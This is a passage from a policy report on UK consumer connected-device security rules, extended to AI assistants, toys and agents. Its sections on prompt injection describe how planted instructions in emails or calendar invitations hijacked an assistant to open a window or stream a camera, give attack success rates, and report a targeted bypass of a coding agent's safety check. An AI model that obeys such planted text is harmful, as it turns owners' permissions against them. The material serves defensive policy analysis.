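This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes text that the assistant later reads. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 explains that someone could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Agents that browse the web are more exposed, because any page or advertisement could carry an instruction. Anthropic notes that these agents can also fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

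### Why there is no complete fix

SQL injection is an older attack that works in a similar way. For example, a website may ask for a visitor's name and insert the answer into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

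This fix does not work for language models, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. A model receives a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process separates the maker's instructions from the owner's question or the stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model may still follow them.

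David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. He warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword an attack, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

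A promise of updates is worth less for an AI model than for a camera, because a new kind of attack may defeat the protection the last update added.

### A calendar invitation that could operate a home

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini-powered assistant. The researchers hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, which the assistant read when the victim asked about upcoming events. In a smart-home version, the hidden instructions were to wait until the user typed a common reply, such as "thanks", and then open a window through Google Home. The command to open the window therefore came right after the user's own words rather than the attacker's.

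Another invitation made the assistant open a video call that streamed the victim's camera. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attacker did not need to study the victim beforehand or stay in contact with the hijacked assistant. The invitation could take effect whenever the victim asked about their calendar, but it did not always work.

The researchers told Google about the attacks before publishing them. Google then added defences, including requests for confirmation before sensitive actions and software that looks for injected instructions. Of the three British rules, only the duty to publish a reporting contact would clearly have helped here.

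### How often attacks succeed

The best models have become much harder to hijack. In tests that Anthropic published in February 2026, its model operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Attackers allowed up to 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% when Anthropic switched on extra safeguards. In a similar test in September, only 2 of 2,800 attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded.

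Other tests of the same model gave very different results. Most used attacks from Gray Swan, a security company. The safeguards in the last column are "probes", which inspect incoming content for injected instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a second check that blocks dangerous commands before the agent carries them out.

| What the agent did | Test design | Successful attacks without these safeguards | With them |
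|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, using tools and operating a computer | 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios | 0.1% on the first attempt, 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each, by an automated attacker | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding | The same scenarios, with a stronger automated attacker | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
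| Operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |

The two coding tests with automated attackers differed only in the attacker. The stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded six times as often. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the test scenarios themselves, while real attackers don't know exactly what they will face and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is weaker for consumer products because a popular speaker works much the same way in every house, so a criminal can buy one and practise on it.

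In the stronger coding test, every successful attack was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate filter, designed to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, had sent about 64% of the requests to the older model. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A toy maker that rents a model should therefore ask which other models might answer in that model's place. It would also need to repeat its tests after each upgrade, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared only ten weeks after the September results.

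A product's resistance to these attacks depends heavily on which model it uses. Attacks from public competitions succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. But a cheap gadget that uses a cheap model could easily be much less secure than the best results suggest. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that in a review of 100 AI agents already in use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document.

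A small maker may also struggle to compare how well models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat looked at what four companies had published by late spring 2026. Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent, OpenAI had given a single score for one kind, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered the subject again in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect injections. The lower score matters more for an assistant that reads its owner's email, because an attacker can put an indirect injection in a message.

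### Why a pass mark would make a poor rule

Even if ministers required every AI product to resist, say, 99% of attacks, a product that met this standard could still put many people at risk. If a criminal emails a million people and the attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each person's assistant, about 1,000 attacks will succeed.

The score also depends heavily on who designs the test. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, against the automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. His attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so a filter looking for malicious instructions might have found nothing to block.

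A model's score can change when the test changes. In July, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing some test settings. A larger test is not always better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that large collections of attacks may contain the same attack thousands of times, and that training on more attacks can make agents easier to hijack.

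Even a perfect score on the 110 browser scenarios leaves some doubt. If they were a random sample of the traps an agent might meet, an agent that fell for 2.7% of all traps would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 110. Real attackers, however, look for traps that work rather than choosing at random. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, bases its tests on attacks the company has found in the real world, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers.

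After about 6,000 attempts to hijack one AI assistant failed, Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, accepted that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model anywhere that an injection could do irreversible damage (Willison, 2026). Tests are useful for choosing between models, but a legal minimum should also limit what a hijacked model can do.

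### Where a conversation goes

A product can also expose private information without any attack on its model. If a child tells a talking toy that she is home alone until six, for example, there could be several copies of her statement, depending on the toy's design.

| Copy | Who might hold it | Why it might outlast the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of her voice | The toy maker's cloud service | To improve speech recognition |
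| Written conversation | The toy maker and the model provider | So that parents can read it, or so that staff can investigate misuse |
| Memory, such as "home alone after school" | The toy maker | To personalise later conversations |
| Request to another service, such as a search engine | The company that runs the service | For that company's own records |
| Training example | The toy maker or the model provider | To train a later model |

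When a parent deletes a recording in the app, the product may keep the memories it created from it. Training data is even harder to withdraw, because deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Models also sometimes repeat text from their training data.

Memory can also prolong the effects of prompt injection. If an assistant saves a hidden instruction from a stranger's email as a fact about its owner, the instruction could still affect conversations weeks after the owner deletes the email.

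Sometimes the company itself makes conversations public. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had pressed a "share" button, perhaps to send a conversation to one friend, and xAI had put each shared conversation on a web page that search engines could read. Nobody had to guess a password or break into a server. The button worked as xAI had designed it, so there was no flaw for a conventional security update to fix.

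### What data protection law already requires

UK data protection law covers much of this. A company that decides how to use personal data must have a lawful reason to use it, collect only what it needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. It must also protect the data in proportion to the risk. It must tell people who receives their data, though it may list categories of recipient, such as "cloud providers", instead of naming companies. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it deleted.

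In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, explained how it applies to connected products in its *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026). The guidance has sections on children, security, how long to keep data, and how to inform people when several of them use one product. For example, a guest who talks near a smart speaker may never have seen its privacy notice. The guidance also covers the electronic communications privacy rules of 2003, as SCL's *ICO publishes guidance for smart device industry* (2026) notes. Those rules generally require a company to get consent before it reads information from someone's device, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person requested.

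The ICO expects companies to do more than publish a long legal document, writing in the announcement that "genuine transparency is more than a privacy notice". Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) reads this as a rebuke to businesses that hide their data collection in legal language. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) also mentions tools companies should give people to exercise their rights.

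Data protection law is in one way broader than the three security rules, because it applies to chatbots as well as speakers. The law firm Stevens & Bolton expected the ICO's draft guidance to apply to AI service providers and cloud companies as well as manufacturers (*ICO guidance published, and consultation launched for consumer Internet of Things products*, 2025).

UK data protection law is less useful as a minimum standard for products on sale. It requires "appropriate" security, which depends on the circumstances, so a toy maker can't check its product against a short list, and the ICO may not examine the product until something has gone wrong. The law also concerns personal data, while the main harm from a hijacked lock is burglary.

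### Testing the software around the model

In the NCSC's advice, David C recommends that developers use ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what a system can do, instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. The advice draws on ETSI's baseline standard for AI security. Rules for consumer products could take the same approach by requiring makers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model.

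Compliance with such rules would be much easier to check than compliance with a rule against prompt injection, because an inspector wouldn't need to find an attack that works. The maker could connect the speaker to a dummy model that always returns the command to unlock the front door, and the inspector could see whether the door opens. The result would be the same every time and would remain valid when the maker switched to another model, as long as the surrounding software stayed the same.

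The speaker's maker could also comply without the model provider's help, because it usually runs the software that carries out commands even when it rents the model.

### Limited permissions by default

A new assistant should be able to do very little until its owner allows more. Reading email and sending it should be separate permissions, and so should locking a door and unlocking it. An assistant that can lock the door but not unlock it is nearly as convenient at bedtime, and a burglar who hijacks it can't use it to open the door. A laptop agent could start with access to one folder instead of all its owner's files.

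To check this, an inspector could set up a new speaker, connect a test email account and a lock, and accept only the default settings. The dummy model would then try every command the speaker supports. Any command that worked without the owner's permission would be a breach, apart from harmless ones such as playing music.

The owner would have to spend a few minutes on settings, and would sometimes find that something they asked for was not switched on. The rule would fail if makers put a large "allow everything" button on the first screen, because many people would press it. It also would not prevent attacks that use permissions the owner had good reason to grant. Priya wanted her assistant to read and send email, and the attack used those permissions.

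### Confirmation before consequential actions

The assistant could ask Priya before it forwarded her bank email. The rule would need a short list of actions that require confirmation, such as spending money, unlocking a door, deleting files, or sending private information to someone new.

Ordinary software, not the model, must write the question. A hijacked model could describe unlocking the door as turning on the hall light, and Priya would approve it. She should also have to give a specific answer. In the calendar attack, the trigger could be a word as ordinary as "thanks", so a speaker that accepted any polite reply as consent would offer little protection. An inspector could use the dummy model to request each action on the list, check that the question describes the action correctly, and then try vague answers and silence.

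The main danger with approval requests is that people stop reading them. An assistant that asks for approval 30 times a day will make almost 11,000 requests a year, and its owner will probably approve the one malicious request among them. Since mid-August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent has used an automatic safety check by default instead of the usual permission prompts, according to Heaton. This is more convenient, but Rehberger's attack got past the check.

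Consumer products probably need fewer confirmations than coding agents, since most people don't unlock doors or pay new recipients dozens of times a day. The list of actions that require confirmation must stay short, because people who had to approve every calendar entry would get into the habit of approving everything, including the requests that matter.

### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful functions

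Another rule could limit what an assistant may do after it reads something from an outsider. David C cites a simple version from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't unlock Priya's door, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to unlock it either.

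The speaker's cloud service would record that an email had entered the conversation. It would then refuse to unlock doors or send messages until Priya started a new conversation, which would not include the email. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more flexible design that uses two models. One plans the task from the owner's request without reading the email, while the other reads the email but can't operate anything.

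An inspector could send a harmless test email, ask the assistant to read it, and have the dummy model try to unlock the door in the same conversation. The inspector should then repeat the test with a calendar invitation, a web page and a shared document, because a maker might protect one route and forget another.

This rule would have stopped the attack on Priya, but it is less convenient for users than the others. She might reasonably ask the assistant to read the plumber's email and reply that Tuesday is fine. Under a strict rule, the assistant would have to refuse, so makers would want to allow some actions if the owner confirms them.

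The separation can also fail in less obvious ways. Text from an email might enter the assistant's memory and return in a later conversation that the software treats as safe. An email from a friend's account may come from a criminal who has taken it over. A hijacked assistant with no powers can still give its owner false information, such as a fraudster's phone number in place of the bank's.

### A visible list of who receives the data

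The last candidate rule would require makers to publish a short list of every company that receives what people say to the product. The list would give each company's name, what data it gets, how long it keeps the data, and whether it uses them for training. Data protection law already requires some of this information, but a parent may have to search several privacy notices for it and find only the phrase "trusted partners".

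The only burden this rule would place on users is the time it takes to read the list. Makers would have to update it whenever they changed suppliers, and might object that rivals could learn from it which model they rent. The rule still seems worthwhile, because researchers who find a flaw in the model could also use the list to decide whom to contact.

The published list would be hard to check by testing the toy alone. An inspector can watch which servers the toy contacts, but will often see only encrypted traffic to the toy maker's own cloud service, not what happens to the data after that. To check the list, the inspector would need to compare it with the maker's contracts and server records.

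Most parents would probably never read the list of recipients, but consumer groups and journalists would, and they could easily report on a toy that sent children's voices to an advertising company. However, a maker can't list a recipient it doesn't know about. In the Grok case, xAI would have had to realise that its share button made conversations available to search engines, and therefore to anyone. A list also wouldn't stop a criminal who hijacks the assistant, so it should supplement limits on what the assistant can send.

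## Statements of compliance and security labels

A list of data recipients is useless if nobody reads it. Britain already has this problem with the statement of compliance, which must accompany most products the Act covers.

### What the maker signs

The Regulations set out what a statement must contain. The right-hand column fills in the details for an invented talking toy.

| Required content | Example |
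|---|---|
| Product type and batch | Stargazer Bear, batch 0926 |
| Name and address of each manufacturer and any authorised representative | The toy company and its UK representative |
| A declaration that the manufacturer prepared the statement or had it prepared | "The toy company prepared this statement" |
| A declaration that, in the manufacturer's opinion, it has met the rules or a recognised alternative | "In our opinion, we have met the three security requirements" |
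| The support period that applied when the manufacturer first supplied the product | Until 31 December 2031 |
| Signature, name and job of the person signing | The head of product |
| Place and date of issue | Leeds, 14 September 2026 |

The maker declares only its own opinion, and nobody else has to check it before the toy goes on sale. A maker that misunderstood the password rule could sign a truthful statement for a toy that breaks the law. The statement would not excuse the breach, because the maker must also meet the rules. The statement also does not have to name the AI model the toy uses to answer the child or describe any tests.

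Officials deliberately let manufacturers choose how their products are assessed. In DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), they argued that this would reduce costs and avoid shutting out conscientious small firms. Several consultation respondents thought manufacturers should not assess themselves, and one wanted regular independent checks.

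Self-assessment is easier to defend for these three rules than for most others, because an outsider can check two of them by reading the manufacturer's website. An outsider could not use the website to check a rule that a smart speaker must ask its owner before it unlocks a door. If ministers added rules of that kind for AI products, a manufacturer's signed opinion that it had complied would be much weaker evidence.

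The maker and any importer that needs a statement must keep a copy for ten years or the whole support period, whichever is longer. The bear's statement would have to be kept until September 2036. Because it records the original support period, an inspector could use it to catch a maker that had quietly shortened the period on its website. But if the toy leaked children's conversations in March 2028, the statement would not help the inspector find out which AI model the toy was using then.

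### The label that Britain dropped

The government originally wanted something that buyers would see. DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019) proposed a label covering the same three subjects as today's rules, including the month and year when security updates would end. It offered three options:

- **Option A**, which the government preferred, would let shops sell only products with the label.
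- **Option B** would let shops sell only products that met the three rules.
- **Option C** would let shops sell only products whose label showed that they met all 13 guidelines in the government's 2018 code of practice.

Makers would have assessed their own products under all three options. Option A was weaker than Option B, though it may sound stricter, because its label could show either that a product met the rules or that it failed them. As one respondent pointed out, a shop could have gone on selling a camera labelled as failing.

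DCMS received 60 written responses, 46 of which addressed the label. The most common response was to support labelling with reservations, and many respondents accepted positive labels but not negative ones. They expected shops to avoid products with negative labels, and some thought buyers would turn to unlabelled foreign products. Others worried that a printed label would go out of date, or that buyers would trust it too much.

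DCMS then dropped both the compulsory label and the voluntary version it had planned to launch in 2019. It said that attaching labels to physical products would be disruptive, and noted doubts about whether makers would label their own products as insecure and how shops could check makers' claims. It considered making shops give buyers the information instead, but the final rules don't require that either.

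Ministers were right to prefer Option B to Option A, because a label alone does little for strangers harmed by a hijacked camera. But they could have combined the two, as the consultation explicitly allowed. One respondent asked for a way to recognise companies that followed all 13 guidelines, so that firms would not stop at the top three. A graded label on top of the compulsory minimum would have done this. The best argument against it was probably that nobody independent would have checked its claims.

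### Labels from Japan and Singapore

Since December 2025, Britain has recognised security labels from two foreign schemes. A product with a valid JC-STAR STAR-1 label from Japan, or a label at any level of Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, counts as meeting all three British rules and needs no statement of compliance. Both schemes are based on ETSI EN 303 645, so labelled products match or exceed the British requirements, according to the UK Government's *Mutual recognition agreement with Japan and Singapore to simplify compliance* (2025).

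*Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2025) describes the four levels of Singapore's scheme. Each level includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | What the product must meet | Testing by an approved outside lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three baseline requirements on passwords, reporting flaws and updates | None listed |
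| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of ETSI EN 303 645 | None listed |
| 3 | Security considered throughout the product's development | The lab examines the product's compiled software |
| 4 | Resistance to attack | The lab tries to break into the product |

By October 2025 Singapore had labelled more than 800 products, including routers, cameras and smart lights. The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least level 1. British law treats all four levels alike, although a lab has tested a level 4 doorbell by attacking it, while a level 1 doorbell has met only the equivalent of the British minimum. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, but makers get no extra credit in Britain for passing the harder tests.

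Singapore and Japan give less recognition to compliance with British law than the UK gives to their labels. A maker that complies with British law must still apply for Singapore's level 1 label, though the process is simpler, and its access to the Japanese label is faster but not automatic.

The Regulations leave a gap for products with security labels. A maker that relies on the ETSI standard must apply it to all the software that the British rules cover, but a maker that relies on a label does not have to meet this condition. For example, if a speaker's label came from an assessment that ignored the language model behind the speaker, the maker would still count as meeting the British rule on reporting security problems, even if it refused reports about the model.

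The other gap is that the Regulations bar a maker that relies on the ETSI standard from shortening its published support period, but do not repeat this ban for labelled products. The maker of a labelled product could apparently cut the period and still count as compliant until the label expired or the foreign authority withdrew it. Ministers could close both gaps by attaching the same conditions to labels as to the standard.

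British buyers may never see a foreign label because, although the product must hold one, the Regulations do not require the maker to print it on boxes sold in Britain. The label also replaces the statement of compliance, so a labelled product could reach a British buyer with less security information than an unlabelled one.

A maker that relies on a label also depends on another country to keep its scheme running. Finland, which had a mutual recognition arrangement with Singapore, ended its labelling scheme in July 2025.

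### The American and Australian labels

The US Cyber Trust Mark will be a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, but no product carries it yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the main rules in 2024. Makers will have to submit lab tests showing that a product meets standards set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026).

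Finding organisations to run the scheme has taken years. UL Solutions, the safety testing company that was to lead it, withdrew in December 2025 while the FCC was reviewing its alleged ties to China. An industry group, the ioXt Alliance, replaced it in April 2026. Other companies will approve individual products, but the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditonally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) states that companies with conditional approval cannot yet authorise labels. Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge, wants labels on products in 2027.

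Under the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the American label will combine a fixed printed mark with a QR code that links to a public registry, where the information can change. A shopper could use the registry to find out how long the maker promises security support and how to set up the device safely.

The FCC is now deciding how long approval should last. A committee of stakeholders recommended five years between renewals to limit the burden on makers, while the responsible FCC bureau prefers three because threats change quickly. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that officials are also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products for children. The public can comment until 23 December 2026.

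Makers may still hesitate to join. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC declined to create a "safe harbor", which would have given participants some protection from lawsuits. If hackers break into a labelled camera, its owner might use the label as evidence that the maker misrepresented its security. That legal risk should discourage careless claims, but it may also deter companies that take security seriously.

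Australia announced a pilot of its own label in September 2026, with the first products due in October. Information Age's *Smart devices get cyber safety rating* (2026) describes a sticker with a rating out of four, much like Singapore's. Level 1 covers the three rules already compulsory in Australia. Level 2 adds stronger authentication and secure communication and storage, level 3 secure design practices, and level 4 penetration testing. Telstra, Electrolux and two other device makers supported the launch, but the large technology companies had not joined.

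| | UK statement | Singapore's label | US label | Australia's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, unless the product has a recognised label | Only for Wi-Fi routers | No | No, although the level 1 rules are |
| Who checks the product? | The maker | Approved labs, at levels 3 and 4 | Labs, for every product | Five testing companies set the rating rules |
| What does the buyer see? | Perhaps nothing, since the statement can be digital | One to four asterisks | A mark and a QR code | A sticker with a rating out of four |

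The Australian badge also serves as the product's statement of compliance. Britain could sensibly copy this, because it turns a document that hardly anyone reads into one that shoppers can see.

### Do labels change what people buy?

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) found that participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. The study used a discrete choice experiment, in which participants chose between imaginary devices that differed in price, functions and security label, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

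Participants were generally willing to pay the most for better functions, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security. The result for the negative label suggests that makers had good commercial reasons to oppose one in 2019. It also supports making such labels compulsory, since no maker would volunteer to use a label that doesn't help its sales.

Participants in this kind of experiment don't take a product home, and the label gets far more attention than it would in a busy shop. Attention alone can change the answers, as it did in the earlier British survey, where people who had just finished a task about device security offered more for a safer camera. Emami-Naeini and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving people a financial reason to answer honestly, but the participants still knew they were in a study.

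Sales figures avoid both problems, but they are also affected by factors other than security information. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) found that affordable devices tended to sell better when they came with security and privacy information at the point of purchase, but could not establish why. Companies that publish such information may also have better-known brands or spend more on advertising, which would raise their sales anyway.

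An online shop could test whether security labels affect what people buy by showing a label to a random half of its visitors. Suppose 2% of visitors buy a secure camera without the label and 2.4% buy it with the label. The shop would need about 21,000 visitors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large retailer could probably get within weeks. The American and Australian schemes would be good places to run this test before governments decide whether to make labels compulsory.

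The design of the label matters too. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to use four designs to compare light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. Participants first thought the most detailed labels would help them most, but moved towards simpler ones after comparing some products. A government that only asked people which label they liked, before they had used any, could easily choose the wrong design.

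*Ask the Experts* (Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short label on the package and a longer one online, to keep the label simple without losing the detail. The design drew on one round of interviews and two rounds of surveys with 22 privacy and security experts about what a label should include. All 15 consumers who tried a prototype understood the short label. Some did not understand parts of the longer one but still wanted it, partly so they could look up unfamiliar terms. The experts also wanted some technical details in the longer label to help hold companies accountable.

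Even a well-designed voluntary label leaves out the products that most need one. Emami-Naeini told Duke Today (*Smart Devices*, 2023) that companies could opt out if they feared a label would drive customers away, and recommended making labels compulsory.

Careful small firms may stay out as well, because a test costs about the same however many units they sell. Suppose a lab test costs £20,000, the extra security costs £2 per camera, and buyers will pay £5 more for a camera that has it and carries a label. The maker has £3 per camera left for the test, so it needs to sell about 6,700 cameras to break even. A firm that sells 1,000 would lose £17,000. A product could therefore lack a label because it is insecure or because it sells too few units to cover the test, and buyers cannot tell which.

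### Would buyers take a label as a guarantee?

An accurate label can still mislead people. For example, the owner of a doorbell labelled as meeting three security rules may conclude that nobody can hack it. Some people who responded to DCMS in 2019 feared this, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign in their study participants' comments that labels created a false sense of security.

Comments during an experiment are fairly weak evidence about how people will treat a labelled doorbell two years later, when it stops getting updates. People can be complacent without a label too, since many assume that any smart device on sale is secure. A rating of one out of four might correct this assumption, because it shows that the product could be more secure.

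The risk is greater for AI products because "security" can sound like a promise about everything the product does. A parent who sees a security label on a talking toy may assume that someone has checked what it says to children. But a lab could confirm that the toy's recordings are safe from strangers and never ask the toy a question. Unless someone has also tested the toy's answers, the label should state plainly that it doesn't cover them.

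### What a label could truthfully say about an AI product

The existing device schemes could label some AI products. Singapore's agreement with Britain covers smart home assistants, so a speaker with an AI assistant could qualify. But all four foreign schemes label only devices, so they leave out a chatbot in a browser and an agent that the owner installs on a laptop.

It is less clear whether the American rules cover the rented model in a talking toy. They count phone apps and cloud services as part of the product if it needs them to do more than basic tasks. But they exclude components from other companies that the maker does not control, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. A toy maker chooses its model provider but can't change the model, so it could argue that the model is outside its control. The toy might then carry the mark even though nobody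 had tested the model that talks to the child. The FCC could prevent this by treating any component that the maker selects and pays for as under the maker's control.

Some claims about an AI product stay true for much longer than others.

| Claim on the label | When it stops being reliable |
|---|---|
| "Conversations will work until at least December 2029" | When the maker closes the service early or goes bankrupt |
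| "Always asks before it unlocks a door" | When the maker changes the software that carries out commands |
| "Sends recordings only to these two companies" | When the maker changes suppliers |
| "Resisted 99% of test attacks in September 2026" | When the model changes or attackers find better methods |
| "Protected against prompt injection" | It was never reliable |

The second claim can still hold after the model changes, because a tester can check it with a dummy model that always tries to unlock the door. The fourth remains true as a statement about the past, but a shopper in 2028 would probably think it describes the product then on sale.

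### Printed, live and lapsing labels

Suppose a toy leaves the factory in September 2026 with a model that has passed a lab's tests. In March 2027 the toy maker switches to a cheaper model that is easier to trick, and in June a parent buys the toy from a shop.

A printed label would still show the September result. The maker printed it honestly, but it describes a model that the toy no longer uses. A live label, such as a web page that opens from a QR code, could show that the model changed in March and that nobody had tested the new one. This works only if the maker updates the page and the parent scans the code. An independent body should therefore run the page and keep the old entries, so that the maker can't quietly rewrite them. The FCC is considering a government-hosted address for its QR codes, which would also make them harder to counterfeit.

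A third kind of label would lapse in March, when the model changed, and become valid again once the new model passed the tests. The box in the shop would look the same, so the parent would still have to scan the code. In practice, a lapsing label is a live label with a strict rule for when it switches off. Its advantage is that the parent sees "not valid" instead of having to work out what a change of model means.

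Models change often, which is an obvious problem for labels. Anthropic released a new version of its Fable model ten weeks after its September test results. A toy that changed models every ten weeks would use about 16 models in the three years between American label renewals, or 26 if the FCC chose five years. If the label lapsed at every change and each new test took three weeks, the toy would lack a valid label 30% of the time.

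Such a rule could also make products less secure, because a maker might keep an old model to protect its label even when a newer one resisted attacks better. The maker should instead be able to test the new model before switching and keep the label if it passes. The label would lapse only if the maker switched without filing results. The same should apply when a product gains a new ability, such as unlocking doors, even if the model stays the same.

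It is less clear how to treat the maker's standing instructions to the model. A small change to them could weaken a product as much as switching to a new model, but makers may edit them every week. Random checks would probably work better than automatic lapsing for these edits. The toy maker would also need a contract that requires its provider to announce model changes, since it can't report a change it doesn't know about.

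None of this helps the family that bought the toy in December and has no reason to scan the box again, so the toy's app should notify them when the label lapses.

A reasonable design would print only claims that are unlikely to change, such as the date until which conversations will work and whether the product asks before it does anything risky. The code beside them would link to the current model, the date of the last test and the list of companies that receive recordings. Before choosing the wording, a government could test each line separately. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues did this for ordinary devices in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*. With 1,371 participants, they measured how well each item conveyed risk and how it affected willingness to buy.

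Labels that lapse would fit fairly easily into British law, because the Regulations recognise a foreign label only while it is valid. If Singapore withdrew a toy's label after its model was changed without testing, the toy's maker would also lose automatic compliance in Britain, and would have to meet the three rules directly and issue a statement. But the Regulations refer to the April 2025 edition of Singapore's scheme, so if Singapore added AI tests in a later edition, labels under that edition might not count in Britain until ministers updated the reference.

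## Who must comply, and how the rules are enforced

Makers assess their own products, so some will reach the shops with unnoticed faults. To deal with these faults, the Act relies first on the companies that make, import and sell the products, and then on OPSS.

### One faulty camera, from factory to shop

Suppose a Chinese company makes a home camera under its own brand, a British company imports it and a shop sells it. A researcher finds that every unit has the password "admin" and tells all three. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* gives each company different duties.

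| | Maker | Importer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Meet the three rules and supply a statement of compliance | Make sure the statement comes with the camera, and keep a copy | Make sure the statement comes with the camera |
| When told of a possible breach | Investigate | Investigate | No duty to investigate |
| Once aware of the breach | Keep the camera from customers and fix the fault | Stop selling the camera and contact the maker | Stop selling the camera and contact the maker |
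| Whom to notify | OPSS, any other maker, and the importers and shops it supplied | OPSS and the shops it supplied | OPSS, its own supplier and any business it supplied |
| Records to keep for ten years | Investigations and breaches | Investigations | None |

The importer and the shop do not have to test the camera, so they could import and sell it without breaking their duties, even if the maker had broken its own.

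The shop has no duty to investigate, but it can't safely ignore the researcher, because it must contact the maker and notify OPSS if it is aware, or "ought to be aware", of the breach. People who have already bought the camera may hear nothing, because the companies must tell them only in circumstances that ministers specify in regulations.

A company also counts as the maker if it sells someone else's product under its own name. A supermarket that put its brand on the Chinese camera would therefore have all the duties in the first column.

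The rules apply each time a business supplies a new unit, so cameras that left the factory before April 2024 but were still in a warehouse had to comply. Makers told researchers working for DSIT that they might have to scrap such stock. ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* reported that importers and retailers were renegotiating contracts with makers, which added legal fees.

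### What OPSS can do

If the companies do not fix the problem themselves, OPSS can use five main powers under Chapter 3 of the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*.

| Power | Effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | The company must meet a duty by a deadline | OPSS has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the duty |
| Stop notice | The company must stop an activity, such as selling the camera | OPSS has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity breaks a duty, or is likely to |
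| Recall notice | The company must arrange for customers to return the camera | The companies' response is inadequate, and a compliance notice, stop notice or forfeiture would not be enough |
| Penalty notice | The company must pay a fine | OPSS concludes that the company probably broke a duty |
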